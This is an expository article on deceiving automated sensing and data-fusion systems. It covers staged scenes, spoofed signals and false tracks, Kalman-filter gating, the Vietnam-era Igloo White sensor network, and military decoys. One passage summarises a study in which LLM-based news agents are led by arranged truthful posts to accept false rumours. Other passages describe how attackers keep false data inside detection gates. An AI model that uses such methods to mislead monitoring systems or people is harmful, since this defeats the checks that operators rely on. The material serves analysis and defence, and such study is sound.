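# Deceiving automated systems with manufactured circumstances

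## What a manufactured circumstance is and how data fusion judges evidence

An automated system gets information about its surroundings only through instruments. An air-defence network relies on radar returns, a ship's autopilot on satellite positions, and a thermostat on a single thermometer. Anyone who arranges what those instruments pick up can steer the system without touching its software. A *manufactured circumstance* is a situation that an adversary arranges so that an automated system detects it and treats it as real. The system then responds as designed, but to a false situation.

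Jamming, unlike a manufactured circumstance, drowns a sensor in noise so that it reports nothing useful. The operator loses information but usually learns that something is wrong, because the screen fills with static. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, a 2020 survey by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues that aimed to give the field a common vocabulary, separates jamming, which denies service, from spoofing, which introduces false data.

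An intruder who rewrites a computer program or seizes its controls changes how the machine runs, and an inspector can in principle find the change. A manufactured circumstance, however, may leave the code intact and the sensors working.

A manufactured circumstance adds false evidence, unlike concealment, which removes true evidence. *JP 3-13.4*, the US military's joint publication on military deception, also distinguishes the two, treating camouflage and concealment as protection for a deception. They can overlap, however. For example, a recording of an empty corridor played into a security camera's feed conceals anyone there by adding false evidence that the corridor is empty.

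### Where the falsehood enters

An adversary can place the falsehood in front of the sensor, in the sensor's input, or in the data that leave it.

A *staged scene* consists of real objects or real activity, which working sensors report correctly. Panoff and colleagues give the example of someone warming the air around the thermometer of an automated house. The thermometer measures that air accurately, but the control program then mistakes the reading for the temperature of the house.

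A *counterfeit signal* is energy sent into a sensor to imitate what a real object or transmitter would send. The resulting reading matches no real object or event. For example, a transmitter that broadcasts in the format of GPS satellites, but more strongly, causes a receiver to compute the wrong position.

A *false report* is untrue data inserted into the stream after sensing. Radars in a network often exchange tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position and movement, because raw measurements would overload the links. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) examines an attacker who takes over a sensor's communication channel and inserts "spoofed tracks" that correspond to no physical target. The paper distinguishes these from the "false tracks" of the older literature, which arise accidentally from false alarms or from confusing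 one object with another.

Where a deception enters the system largely determines which other instruments could reveal it. If someone warms the air around a thermometer, a second thermometer on the same wall will also read high, so comparing the two won't reveal the deception. A forged satellite signal doesn't affect a radar or a compass, so either could reveal a false position. A spoofed track appears in the merged picture even though no sensor in the network detected anything, so comparing it with the raw measurements would expose it, if they were kept.

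### External and internal information

*Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) is a detailed early account of how deception affects automated decision aids. The study, from the State University of New York at Buffalo for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, considered two opposed commanders, each relying on a computer that merges reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield.

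They borrowed a distinction from Air Force doctrine of the time between two kinds of information that an attacker might corrupt. External information is what the enemy's surveillance gathers from the world, so an attacker manipulates it indirectly, by controlling what the surveillance can observe. Internal information is already in the enemy's computers and networks, and an attacker who breaks into them can manipulate it directly. The doctrine's historical example of deception uses external information. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies dropped two bombs in the Pas de Calais for each bomb in Normandy, and the German defenders misjudged where the landings would come. Its example of an "information attack" uses internal information. The attacker inserts false data into a radar's data stream so that anti-aircraft missiles miss.

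Staged scenes and counterfeit signals both work on external information. False reports can too, as when a ship's crew broadcasts a false position over a channel open to everyone, but an attacker may instead break into a system, such as a radar network, to send them.

The distinction matters because a defender has some control over its own networks and can guard them, but has much less control over what an adversary does within view of its sensors. Llinas and colleagues described the indirect side as more or less uncontrollable by either party, so the defender must judge the evidence once it has arrived.

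### From measurements to a situation

The usual way to judge evidence is to consult several sources. *Data fusion* combines data from several sensors or other sources into one estimate of what is there and what is happening. *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking*, a 2004 conference tutorial by Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft observed by both a pulsed radar and an infrared camera. The radar measures distance well but direction poorly, and the camera measures direction well but can't measure distance, so together they locate the aircraft more accurately than either does alone.

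Engineers commonly describe fusion by levels, following a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence committee. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) describes level 0 as detecting signals and features, level 1 as estimating the state of single objects such as vehicles, level 2 as estimating how objects relate to one another, and level 3 as estimating what the situation means for somebody's goals. The original model also had a level 4, which steers the sensors and the fusion process itself. At each level from 0 to 3, the program decides which inputs belong together and then makes an estimate from them.

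For single objects, deciding what belongs together is called *association*. A radar sweep returns some measurements from aircraft and others from clouds, interference or false alarms, with no labels to tell them apart. The nearest-neighbour method takes the measurement closest to the object's predicted position and discards the rest. Probabilistic data association averages the measurements, weighting each by the probability that it came from the object. Under both methods, a false measurement gains influence by lying close to the prediction, so an adversary who can guess the prediction has an advantage.

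The 1998 study divided association into generating hypotheses that could explain the data, scoring them, and selecting among them. The basic requirement is that the true hypothesis be among those generated. Many deceptions succeed because it is not. A program whose possible explanations are limited to "tank", "truck" and "clutter" cannot select "inflatable tank", however good its data.

*Estimation* follows, most often with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that blends a prediction with a measurement according to how uncertain each of them is. In one dimension, with P for the variance of the prediction and R for the variance of the measurement, the update is:

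- gain K = P / (P + R)
- new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)
- new variance = (1 − K) × P

The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the *residual*, or *innovation* in the tracking literature. When the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise, K is near 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. In the opposite case, K is near 0 and the measurement has little effect.

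Suppose a filter tracking a lorry on a straight road predicts that it is at the 1,000-metre mark, with a variance of 100 square metres, or a standard deviation of 10 metres. A radar with a variance of 25 square metres puts it at 1,020 metres. The gain is 100/125, or 0.8, and the residual is 20 metres, so the new estimate is 1,016 metres. The variance drops to 20 square metres, a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres.

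Before the update, the filter applies a *gate*, a limit on the residual beyond which it rejects the measurement. The residual of a genuine measurement has variance P + R, here 125. The filter divides the squared residual by this variance and compares the result with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. A threshold of 6.63 accepts 99 per cent of genuine measurements and puts the gate about 29 metres either side of the prediction. The lorry's measurement gives 400/125, or 3.2, so it passes.

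Gating rejects crude falsehoods, such as a measurement that puts the lorry 200 metres up the road. But suppose the prediction of 1,000 metres was exactly right and an adversary supplies a measurement of 1,028. It passes the gate and moves the estimate 22 metres away from the true position. The variance still drops to 20, because the formula for the new variance does not include the measurement. The filter therefore increases the confidence it reports by the same amount whether the measurement is true or false.

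The problem gets worse at the next sweep. If the lorry's unpredictable movement has added 20 square metres of variance by then, the gate extends about 21 metres either side of the prediction. A perfectly accurate measurement of the lorry's true position, 22 metres away, falls outside the gate, so the filter discards it as an outlier. Patient attackers exploit the gate by moving a false position slowly enough to stay inside it. In some systems, including power grids, an attacker can choose false data that leave the residual unchanged.

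Gating also distorts the statistics engineers use to judge whether a filter is working properly. Only measurements inside the gate reach the later stages, so the accepted residuals are smaller than the theory for all residuals predicts, even when every assumption of the filter holds. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Barak Or, 2025) gives a formula for the size of this effect. For the lorry's 99 per cent gate, the variance of the accepted residuals is about 7.5 per cent too small. A filter that tunes its own noise settings on accepted data will underestimate the noise, and may tighten the gate and reject more valid measurements. The rejected measurements are therefore worth keeping and studying for signs of deception.

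Llinas and colleagues identified another weakness at this level. Tracking algorithms cannot remove systematic bias on their own, and a large enough bias looks like a manoeuvre by the target. If the algorithm adjusts its gates wrongly in response while other objects are nearby, it may mistake their measurements for the target's and lose the track. The researchers judged that an attack that induced false biases inside the system could severely degrade it, and that designers should protect this part in particular.

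### Situation assessment and its weaknesses

Levels 2 and 3 turn a list of objects into a statement such as "an armoured unit is preparing to cross the river". The systems that Llinas and colleagues had in mind did this by comparing incoming data with written knowledge of enemies' doctrine, formations and usual sequence of movements. These levels test whether a pattern fits an expectation, much as a residual tests whether a measurement fits a prediction. An adversary who knows the expectation can act it out.

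They wrote that such a system should be "deceived, not jammed". The deceiver must not be so clever that the program fails to produce any inference, because the aim is to make it produce a wrong one. They counted a system as deceived when it still delivers its products, those products contain errors caused by intentional deception, and the errors give the deceiver an advantage. By that standard, a system that crashes under false data has not been deceived. The definition also limits the deceiver to false data that the program can process and that will pass its plausibility checks.

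The study lists seven weaknesses in the knowledge such systems hold. The knowledge relies on the past, which makes it insensitive to innovative behaviour, and it rests on doctrine, which an enemy can follow just to mislead. The system accepts observations without cross-validating them, and it sets aside the unexpected as an anomaly when it might be a clue. It may also over-generalise by reading a cause into a regularity. In the study's example, a program observes an enemy's maintenance routine and concludes that the equipment requires that maintenance. The last two weaknesses come from how the system is built. Nobody checked its knowledge for consistency, and the program has no representation of where that knowledge ends.

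Few of these look dated. The complaint about anomalies describes the gate quite well, since a gate exists to set the unexpected aside.

Deception can begin long before a conflict. Much of the stored knowledge comes from peacetime intelligence, so an adversary can corrupt the knowledge base by behaving misleadingly during military exercises. Years later, the adversary's real behaviour may then fail to match the stored pattern, or staged behaviour may match it perfectly.

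A deception may also help the deceiver after it is discovered, if operators then discount true alarms. Llinas and colleagues reviewed research on how people trust automation and found it discouraging, because people tolerate little failure from automated aids and trust is hard to restore once an aid has misled them.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Data fusion relies on the assumption that different sensors' errors are unrelated. Kalandros and colleagues state in passing that measurements of one target from different sensors are generally uncorrelated. If sensors err for different reasons, two of them will seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, so their agreement is strong evidence.

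Suppose that an enemy vehicle is on a certain stretch of road in 1 hour out of 1,000. A sensor detects the vehicle in 95 per cent of the hours when it is there, and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours when the road is empty. Over a million hours, the vehicle is there for 1,000 and the sensor detects it in 950 of them. The sensor also gives 9,990 false alarms in the 999,000 empty hours. A vehicle is therefore there for only about 9 per cent of alarms.

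A second sensor of the same quality can make alarms much more reliable. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both detect the vehicle in about 902 of the 1,000 real hours (0.95 × 0.95), and both give a false alarm in only 1 of every 10,000 empty hours, or about 100 hours in total. When both sensors give an alarm, a vehicle is present in about 902 of 1,002 cases, a probability of about 0.90.

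Now suppose an adversary places a dummy vehicle in another 1 hour out of every 1,000, and the dummy triggers both sensors with probability 0.9. This adds 900 double alarms per million hours. Real vehicles then account for 902 of roughly 1,902 double alarms, so the probability that a double alarm comes from a real vehicle falls to about 0.47. A fusion program that has no hypothesis for "dummy" will still report 0.90.

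The sensors are as accurate as before and their random false alarms are still independent, but they are all observing the same object on the road. A *common cause* is one event or adversary that makes several sensors wrong in the same way at the same time. It invalidates the multiplication used to reach 0.90. Each additional alarm still multiplies the odds of a real vehicle against an empty road by 95 (0.95 / 0.01). But if the dummy triggers each sensor as reliably as a vehicle does, the same alarm multiplies the odds of a real vehicle against a dummy by only 1 (0.95 / 0.95). The table gives the probability that the vehicle is real when every sensor sounds an alarm and the dummy is that convincing.

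| Sensors in alarm | No staging | Staging in 1 hour out of 1,000 | Staging in 1 hour out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

When dummies are as common as vehicles, no number of sensors can raise the probability that an apparent vehicle is real above one half. In general, the maximum equals the share of real vehicles among all the things that look like vehicles. That share is hard to estimate because the adversary sets it. People stage scenes when they benefit from it, so a rate measured over ten quiet years may be a poor guide to the night of an attack.

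Agreement can even count against a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a Roman pot that might come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element, in which a positive result suggests Britain, indicates the right origin 70 per cent of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from workshops that added the element during production, and these contaminated pots test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks at about 95 per cent after five positive results in a row. It then declines, because a longer run of positives is more typical of a contaminated pot than of an uncontaminated British one. After twenty straight positives it is about 62 per cent, and with more it approaches 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the contaminated pots were British, it would approach 80 per cent instead.

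They applied the same model to police identity parades. If the odds of guilt start even and 1 parade in 100 is biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent.

A dummy built to be noticed would behave like the contaminated pot. If it triggers each sensor with probability 0.99, against 0.95 for a real vehicle, then the chance of a real vehicle after ten alarms out of ten is about 0.40, lower than after three alarms, because sensors miss a real vehicle more often than they miss the dummy.

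Fusion engineers correct for the common causes they can model. If a radar's position is slightly wrong on the map, all its targets shift together, so engineers estimate the radar's position along with the targets' positions. Tracks of the same target from separate processors share the effects of its unpredictable motion, and the standard formulas for merging them allow for that. These corrections rely on the structure of the system, which does not include an adversary's plans.

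Adding interpreters does not help either if they all read the same evidence. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using programs, built on large language models, that gather and summarise news. They arranged truthful fragments of social-media posts so that readers would infer a rumour that no fragment established. For instance, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and the program concluded that there were 13 hostages. Across 1,090 rumours from six events, twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues then tried having five copies of a model vote, and separately having another model judge the five reports alongside the original posts. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent both times.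 Because the five copies read the same posts, their votes are much weaker evidence than five independent observations would be. The case is close to a staged scene because each item is genuine but the arrangement misleads.

Adding a sensor that measures something the staging lacks helps far more than adding another of the same kind. In the earlier example, two alarms gave a probability of 0.47 that the vehicle was real. A third sensor, such as one that detects engine heat, might give an alarm with probability 0.95 for a real vehicle and 0.05 for the dummy. An alarm from this sensor would raise the probability of a real vehicle to about 0.95, while no alarm would lower it to below 0.05.

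*SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a test bench for drone tracking, builds on this principle. It combines radar, the position messages that aircraft broadcast, and mobile-phone signals, and it raises a warning when one source shows something that another fails to corroborate. A counterfeit signal or a false report tends to produce this kind of disagreement because it usually corrupts only one source.

Much of the research on hostile sensor networks likewise assumes that deception comes from particular sensors giving false reports. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) argues that fusion should allow for sensors under an adversary's control. This is sound advice against false reports, but it doesn't help against a staged scene, because every sensor reports accurately and there is none to exclude.

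### Sensors that the deceiver cannot read

Someone who sets up a dummy also needs to know whether the other side has noticed it and drawn the intended conclusion. According to the 1998 study, deceivers typically find out by watching the target's sensors. If a reconnaissance aircraft turns back for a second look, the dummy has worked. *Sensor management*, the part of level 4 that decides where sensors look and when, can therefore thwart deception, especially when it uses advance knowledge of an enemy's likely tricks. Llinas and colleagues do not go into detail, but the argument suggests that sensors should behave in ways outsiders cannot predict or interpret. A deceiver who cannot tell what the sensors are doing does not know which ones to fool or whether the deception has worked.

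A related present-day method has the system itself make small unexpected moves. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) assume an attacker who knows how a drone responds to its controls, how its autopilot computes commands, and where the alarm threshold is set. This attacker can forge satellite positions and LiDAR readings (distances measured with reflected laser pulses) that agree with each other and never trigger the alarm.

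The defence adds small, deliberate perturbations to the control commands. These slightly change the drone's movement, and the sensors that the attacker does not control register the change. The system uses their readings to compute the range of values that the satellite receiver or LiDAR could report if its readings were genuine. Forged readings still follow the flight that the attacker computed from the normal commands, so they drift away from that range, and a reading outside it reveals the forgery. The system chooses perturbations that separate the genuine and forged ranges as fast as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbations' size.

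In simulated drone flights, the method detected stealthy attacks on both sensors. It assumes that the attacker can't tamper with some of the sensors, and simulation is an easier test than real flight with weather and worn hardware.

There is still little work of this kind. *The ML-based sensor data deception targeting cyber physical systems* (2025), a review of machine-learning methods for deceiving systems that link computers to physical equipment, found 13 approaches for offence and 3 for defence. Llinas, the first author of the 1998 study, returned to the subject with Sentz in *Knowing the Enemy, Dealing with Deception, and Situation/Threat Estimation* (2024), which found relatively little work on it in the fusion community and called for more.

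Active probing is also limited because it catches only a forger who must compute what an uncompromised sensor would report and lacks one of the inputs. Someone who builds a staged scene doesn't need to compute sensor readings. When the drone swerves, a plywood tank shifts in the camera's view exactly as a steel one would, so the swerve helps only if it reveals an unpainted side.

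## The sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1967 to 1973

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through the jungle of southern Laos. Trucks traveled mostly at night and under trees, where pilots had trouble seeing them. In December 1967, the US Air Force began using an automated system to detect them. The system had several code names over the years, the best known being Igloo White. Its operations dwindled in 1972 and had stopped by the spring of 1973.

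Aircraft planted two main kinds of sensor. Acoustic sensors were microphones that hung in the treetops or stuck in the ground, and seismic sensors sank into the ground and detected vibration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) says the network had about 20,000 sensors. Far fewer worked at any one time, at least early on, because batteries ran down and many sensors failed. By 23 March 1968, aircraft had dropped 886 sensors along the truck routes, and 177 were still active (Gatlin, *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, 1968).

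The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. From late 1968, two IBM 360-65 computers, among the most powerful of their time, stored and sorted the data there. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, gives the cost of the surveillance equipment as $1.68 billion.

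### From vibration to convoy

Crews dropped the sensors in strings of four to eight along a road. Gatlin, an Air Force colonel, watched the centre at work in March 1968. Every five minutes, each assessment officer received a printout covering the previous 50 minutes. It showed how much of each minute every sensor had been active. The officer looked for activity that passed from one sensor to the next along the string.

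The order of the activations gave the direction of travel. The distance between two sensors, divided by the delay between their activations, gave the speed. If two sensors were 500 metres apart and the second activated 106 seconds after the first, whatever had passed was moving at 17 kilometres per hour. The length of each activation suggested the number of vehicles. In Gatlin's example, the officer reported five trucks moving north at 17 kilometres per hour. Ten minutes later, the convoy should be about 2.8 kilometres farther up the road.

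Calculating a convoy's speed depends on knowing where the sensors are. If an officer believed two sensors were 500 metres apart when the real distance was 750, he would report a speed of 17 kilometres per hour for a convoy travelling at about 25. The Navy aircraft that planted many of the early sensors missed their aiming points along the line of flight by an average of 262 to 715 metres, depending on the two-week period. Crews therefore photographed each drop, and the centre tried to plot where the sensors had landed.

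At first, the centre passed its reports to a command aircraft, which could send a forward air controller, a pilot who finds and marks targets, to look for the trucks. By 1969 the centre could also predict when and where a convoy would arrive. According to Nalty, fighter-bombers flew to the predicted point by radio navigation and saturated the area with baseball-sized bomblets. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets", so the Air Force used weapons that covered a whole zone.

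The sensors also helped judge the strikes. In the original layout, one string detected a convoy, another confirmed its movement, and a last string beyond the strike zone counted the vehicles that came out.

### False alarms before any deception

Many activations had nothing to do with trucks. Gatlin listed exploding bombs, gunfire, animals, thunderstorms and oversensitive sensors among the causes, and Air & Space Forces Magazine adds wind, rain, earth tremors and especially frogs. Microphones picked up sounds from every direction, as far as a kilometre away. Radio interference was also a problem, and Colonel Lee Burcham, who was in charge of targeting at the centre, recalled that voices on a sensor tape might belong to the Saigon police.

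Combining different kinds of sensor helped. When a seismic sensor detected movement, later equipment let an operator switch on a microphone and listen for engines. The Air Force also tried a detector for the electrical noise of petrol engines' ignition systems. In a 1971 test, its readings matched those of nearby acoustic or seismic sensors about 80 per cent of the time. But lightning also set it off, and thunderstorms were already activating the other sensors. A storm could therefore cause false alarms in several kinds of sensor at once. An operator who was listening might recognise the thunder, but could not tell from a count of activations that a storm had caused them.

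The assessment officers told Gatlin that they needed more visual checks to learn which of their reports were right. In January 1968 the centre reported more than 1,200 suspected truck movements, and air controllers confirmed 79 of them, a little over 6 per cent. The rest were not necessarily false, because strikes were already under way in 328 cases, bad weather covered the target in 155, and no controller was free in 138. Another 374 reports ended in "no visual contact". If that means a pilot looked and saw nothing, pilots found trucks in 79 of 453 searches, or 17 per cent. The unsuccessful searches include both false alarms and trucks that had moved on or stopped under the trees.

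The confirmation rate rose to 27.6 per cent in February, then fell to 5.2 per cent in March. Gatlin attributed the fall largely to bad weather. The rate was therefore a poor measure of the sensors' accuracy, but it still made the officers less willing to report targets and less confident in those they did report.

### What the North Vietnamese did to the sensors

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. Gatlin, concerned about secrecy, noted that a Bangkok newspaper had described them on its front page in March 1968. The Air Force later played a Senate committee a tape of a work crew chopping down a tree to reach a sensor and the tree falling on them. This is good evidence that people on the trail found and tampered with sensors, but the evidence that they faked activity to deceive them is much weaker.

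Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to fool the sensors, but it gives no source. Gatlin's wartime report confirms only that animals set sensors off, and it lists them among random causes. The story is plausible, but a herd at walking pace would trip a string of sensors at the speed of marching men, so it would resemble infantry more than trucks.

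The same article says they hung buckets of urine in the trees. This could fool only a chemical sensor, such as the "people sniffer" the article describes, not a microphone or a seismic sensor. Sensors that worked by smell were still being tested in March 1968. Even if the story is true, it can explain little about the truck counts.

The only evidence for recorded sound is Nalty's remark that the enemy could deceive sensors "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". His note for the passage cites only books published between 1978 and 1986. A recording would be a counterfeit signal, and a seismic sensor beside the microphone might expose it by detecting no heavy vehicle.

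The website The Ho Chi Minh Trail repeats stories, which it says are unverified, that soldiers moved sensors or drove trucks in circles around them to suggest a large convoy. If they are true, the circling trucks were a staged scene, and adding microphones or engine detectors would not have exposed it, because the engines were real. A moved sensor would have detected a real truck, but the computer would have placed it on the wrong stretch of road.

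There is much better wartime evidence of deception aimed at cameras. Puchalla's *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, a 1970 article in a classified CIA journal, describes dummy guns made of poles, wooden aircraft, and bomb craters painted on a runway. In August 1964, North Vietnamese naval crews lit smoke pots so that pilots would think the boats were already burning, a trick Puchalla judged quite successful. He does not discuss acoustic or seismic sensors. The article shows that North Vietnam was practiced at deception, which makes the sensor stories more believable but does not confirm any of them.

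Puchalla concluded that the deceptions had generally failed, mainly because of the photo interpreters. But he could describe only the deceptions they had noticed. A dummy gun that fooled everyone would have gone into the records as a real one. Counts of dummy vehicles in later wars have the same problem.

### The dispute over the trucks

Traffic on the trail peaked in the dry season, from about November to May. The Air Force claimed about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in 1968–69, about 10,000 in the next dry season and 20,000 in 1970–71. Yet at the end of that season, the surveillance centre's own analysts estimated that only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time. Both figures could be right only if North Vietnam kept replacing its losses or the same trucks were repeatedly damaged and repaired.

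In April 1971 the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote that the latest claim greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. They added that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the figures by about 30 per cent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, a figure that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary. These discounts would reduce a claim of 20,000 trucks to 14,000 and 5,000 respectively.

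The Air Force's own checks supported the sceptics. In the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance aircraft returned at dawn to photograph the roads where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. According to Nalty, the Air Force left its total unchanged because crews might have reported the wrong position, clouds might have delayed the photographs, or the North Vietnamese might have dragged the wrecks into the jungle.

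Gunships, transport aircraft fitted with guns and night-vision equipment, accounted for most of the 1970–71 claims. Their crews tried to record their attacks on videotape, but explosions blinded the cameras. Analysts could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy a truck. The evidence was even weaker for strikes on positions predicted from sensor data. General Slay, a senior Air Force officer, doubted that anyone could prove these strikes had destroyed a single truck.

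Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later partly defended the Air Force's claims about how many trucks it had destroyed in Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as finding a "rough correspondence" between those claims and the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported. He accepted that this did not prove the claims, but argued that the figures did not differ enough to rule them out from the start.

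Truck imports are weak evidence about losses, though his argument has some force, because a country that keeps buying trucks may well be losing them. Nalty reports that North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. Those imports could have replaced the 4,356 trucks counted as destroyed in the first season, but the later totals are consistent with the imports only if they include many damaged trucks that returned to service. Orders rose in 1971, but North Vietnam was then preparing to invade the South and would have needed more trucks anyway.

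### Judging the network without ground truth

Suppose a string of sensors indicates five trucks, aircraft bomb their predicted position in the dark, and the next string detects nothing. A photograph taken at dawn shows an empty road. The record would be the same whether the bombs destroyed the trucks and work crews removed the wrecks, the drivers turned off into a hidden truck park, or thunder or a loudspeaker set off the first string when there were no trucks.

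The last string of sensors made the problem worse. If it detected nothing after a strike, that was supposed to mean the strike had succeeded. But a convoy that never existed would not reach the last string either, so every false alarm followed by a strike could count as a complete success.

The way analysts estimated supplies could also hide the error. They subtracted the trucks reported destroyed from the number the sensors had counted, then multiplied the remainder by an average load. Suppose the sensors counted 100 trucks and pilots claimed to have destroyed 20, but 10 of those 20 never existed. The calculation leaves 80 trucks, which is correct, because 10 of the 90 real trucks were destroyed. Checking the estimate against the supplies that reached South Vietnam would therefore not reveal that the bombing had destroyed only 11 per cent of the traffic, rather than the apparent 20 per cent.

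Discounting every claim by the same percentage doesn't solve this, because it treats a pilot's exaggeration, a thunderstorm and a trick the same way. Each also needs a different remedy. Better cameras would help with exaggerated damage, and better filtering would help with thunder. With a staged convoy, someone would have to find out what the trucks were carrying and where they went.

The CIA sent small teams into Laos to watch the roads, and their reports could have been used to check the data from at least some of the sensor strings. But the reports arrived slowly, and the Air Force had to suspend bombing wherever a team was working. General David Jones, a senior commander, told interviewers that he preferred sensors partly because they didn't restrict bombing.

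After the first dry-season campaign, the Air Force surveyed people who used the sensor data. Nalty reports that 35 per cent of the 159 who replied called the centre's intelligence entirely accurate, and only 4 per cent thought it was wrong as much as half the time. The respondents included aircrews and staff officers, few of whom could have known what was on the road when a sensor indicated a convoy.

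In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, many of which had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error". He blamed the network's coverage rather than the sensors, because much of the equipment had probably travelled on roads that the Air Force had never found. The invasion showed that the network had missed real traffic, but not how many of the convoys counted in earlier years had been false.

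## Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

A military decoy is a dummy weapon, vehicle or aircraft that an army puts where the enemy will notice it and perhaps shoot at it. Decoys can be staged scenes, such as a plywood tank, or send counterfeit signals, as a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar does. They leave more evidence than the tricks possibly played on the sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, because investigators can look for scraps of canvas and plywood after the fighting stops. NATO sent a team to Kosovo in 1999 to examine what its aircraft had hit, but the findings led to a new dispute.

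### What a dummy must reproduce

Each kind of sensor responds to a different property of a real vehicle, so a dummy that satisfies one may fail another at once.

| Sensor or method | What the dummy must reproduce | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shape, size, colour and shadow | Flat paint or wrong proportions |
| Thermal camera | Warm parts in the right places, which cool at the right rate | An even temperature all over |
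| Radar | Strength and pattern of the reflection | Fabric or wood that reflects too little |
| Radio receiver | Plausible transmissions at plausible times | Silence |
| Repeated observation | Movement | A vehicle that has stood still for a week |
| Study of the surroundings | Wheel tracks, crew, supply lorries | Untouched grass |

The cheapest decoys fool only ordinary cameras. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in April 2024 that Russia had painted images of fighter jets on the tarmac at Kirovske, an air base in occupied Crimea, and at a dozen or more other bases. A painted jet casts no shadow and gives off no engine heat. Ukrainian workshops build dummy howitzers from steel as well as wood so that they also look realistic in thermal images. A Russian factory that once made hot-air balloons produces inflatable tanks meant to fool both thermal cameras and radar. East Germany imitated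 radar emissions by placing decommissioned radars at its missile sites as decoys.

Each extra sensor that a decoy must fool requires another part, which costs money and must be kept consistent with the others. A decoy that reproduced every property of a tank would cost about as much as a tank. The surroundings must also be consistent with the decoy. A warm engine looks odd if no tracks lead to the vehicle, and a busy radio looks odd if nobody delivers fuel. Courand (1989), in *Counter Deception*, a report for the US Navy on protecting decision software, observed that a deception is rarely just a false object. Allied planners drew German attention to the Pas de Calais in 1944 with buildings, radio traffic, reconnaissance flights and leaked documents about an army group that did not exist.

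### What the enemy spends

Ukraine's dummy M777 howitzers cost about $1,000 each, while a real one costs several million. The *exchange ratio* is the cost of the weapons the enemy uses on decoys divided by the cost of the decoys. If a $1 million missile destroys a $1,000 dummy, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. If only one dummy in ten draws a missile, it is 100 to 1. If adding heat and a radar reflection raised the price to $10,000 and half the dummies drew missiles, the ratio would fall to 50 to 1, even though each dummy would be five times as likely to draw a missile.

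That measure, which favors the crude dummy, leaves out the value of the guns that dummies protect. Suppose an army has 10 real guns and 30 dummies, and its enemy has 8 missiles. If the enemy can't tell them apart, about 2 missiles will hit real guns. If a thermal camera exposes 24 of the dummies, the enemy chooses among 10 guns and 6 dummies, and about 5 missiles will hit real guns. Defeating the camera would cost another $9,000 per dummy, or $270,000 in all, and would save about 3 guns worth several million dollars each.

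Sometimes a decoy is more useful for drawing the attention of enemy radars than for making the enemy waste a missile. In the 1991 Gulf War, US drones circled Baghdad to look like attacking aircraft. When Iraqi radars searched for them, allied aircraft fired missiles that home in on radar emissions.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. On 10 June, as the bombing ended, the Pentagon presented approximate numbers of vehicles and guns that the strikes had affected. According to *Disjointed War*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, the Pentagon did not specify whether NATO had destroyed, damaged or only attacked them, although Defense Secretary William Cohen spoke of destruction. Six days later, the Yugoslav general Nebojša Pavković claimed to have lost only 13 tanks. He had also claimed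 to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, but NATO had lost two to enemy fire.

In September, NATO published a more careful count based on nearly 2,000 pil/ot reports. Assessors accepted a strike only if a second source, such as cockpit video, later photographs, a forward air controller or a ground inspection, supported the pilot's report. In *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, defends the method as rigorous and conservative.

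*Newsweek* published far lower numbers in May 2000. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, they came from a working draft dated 3 August 1999, written by investigators who had searched the bombed sites for wreckage. Dejevsky (2000) reports in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* that the draft recorded physical evidence of 58 accurate strikes, while NATO had confirmed 744.

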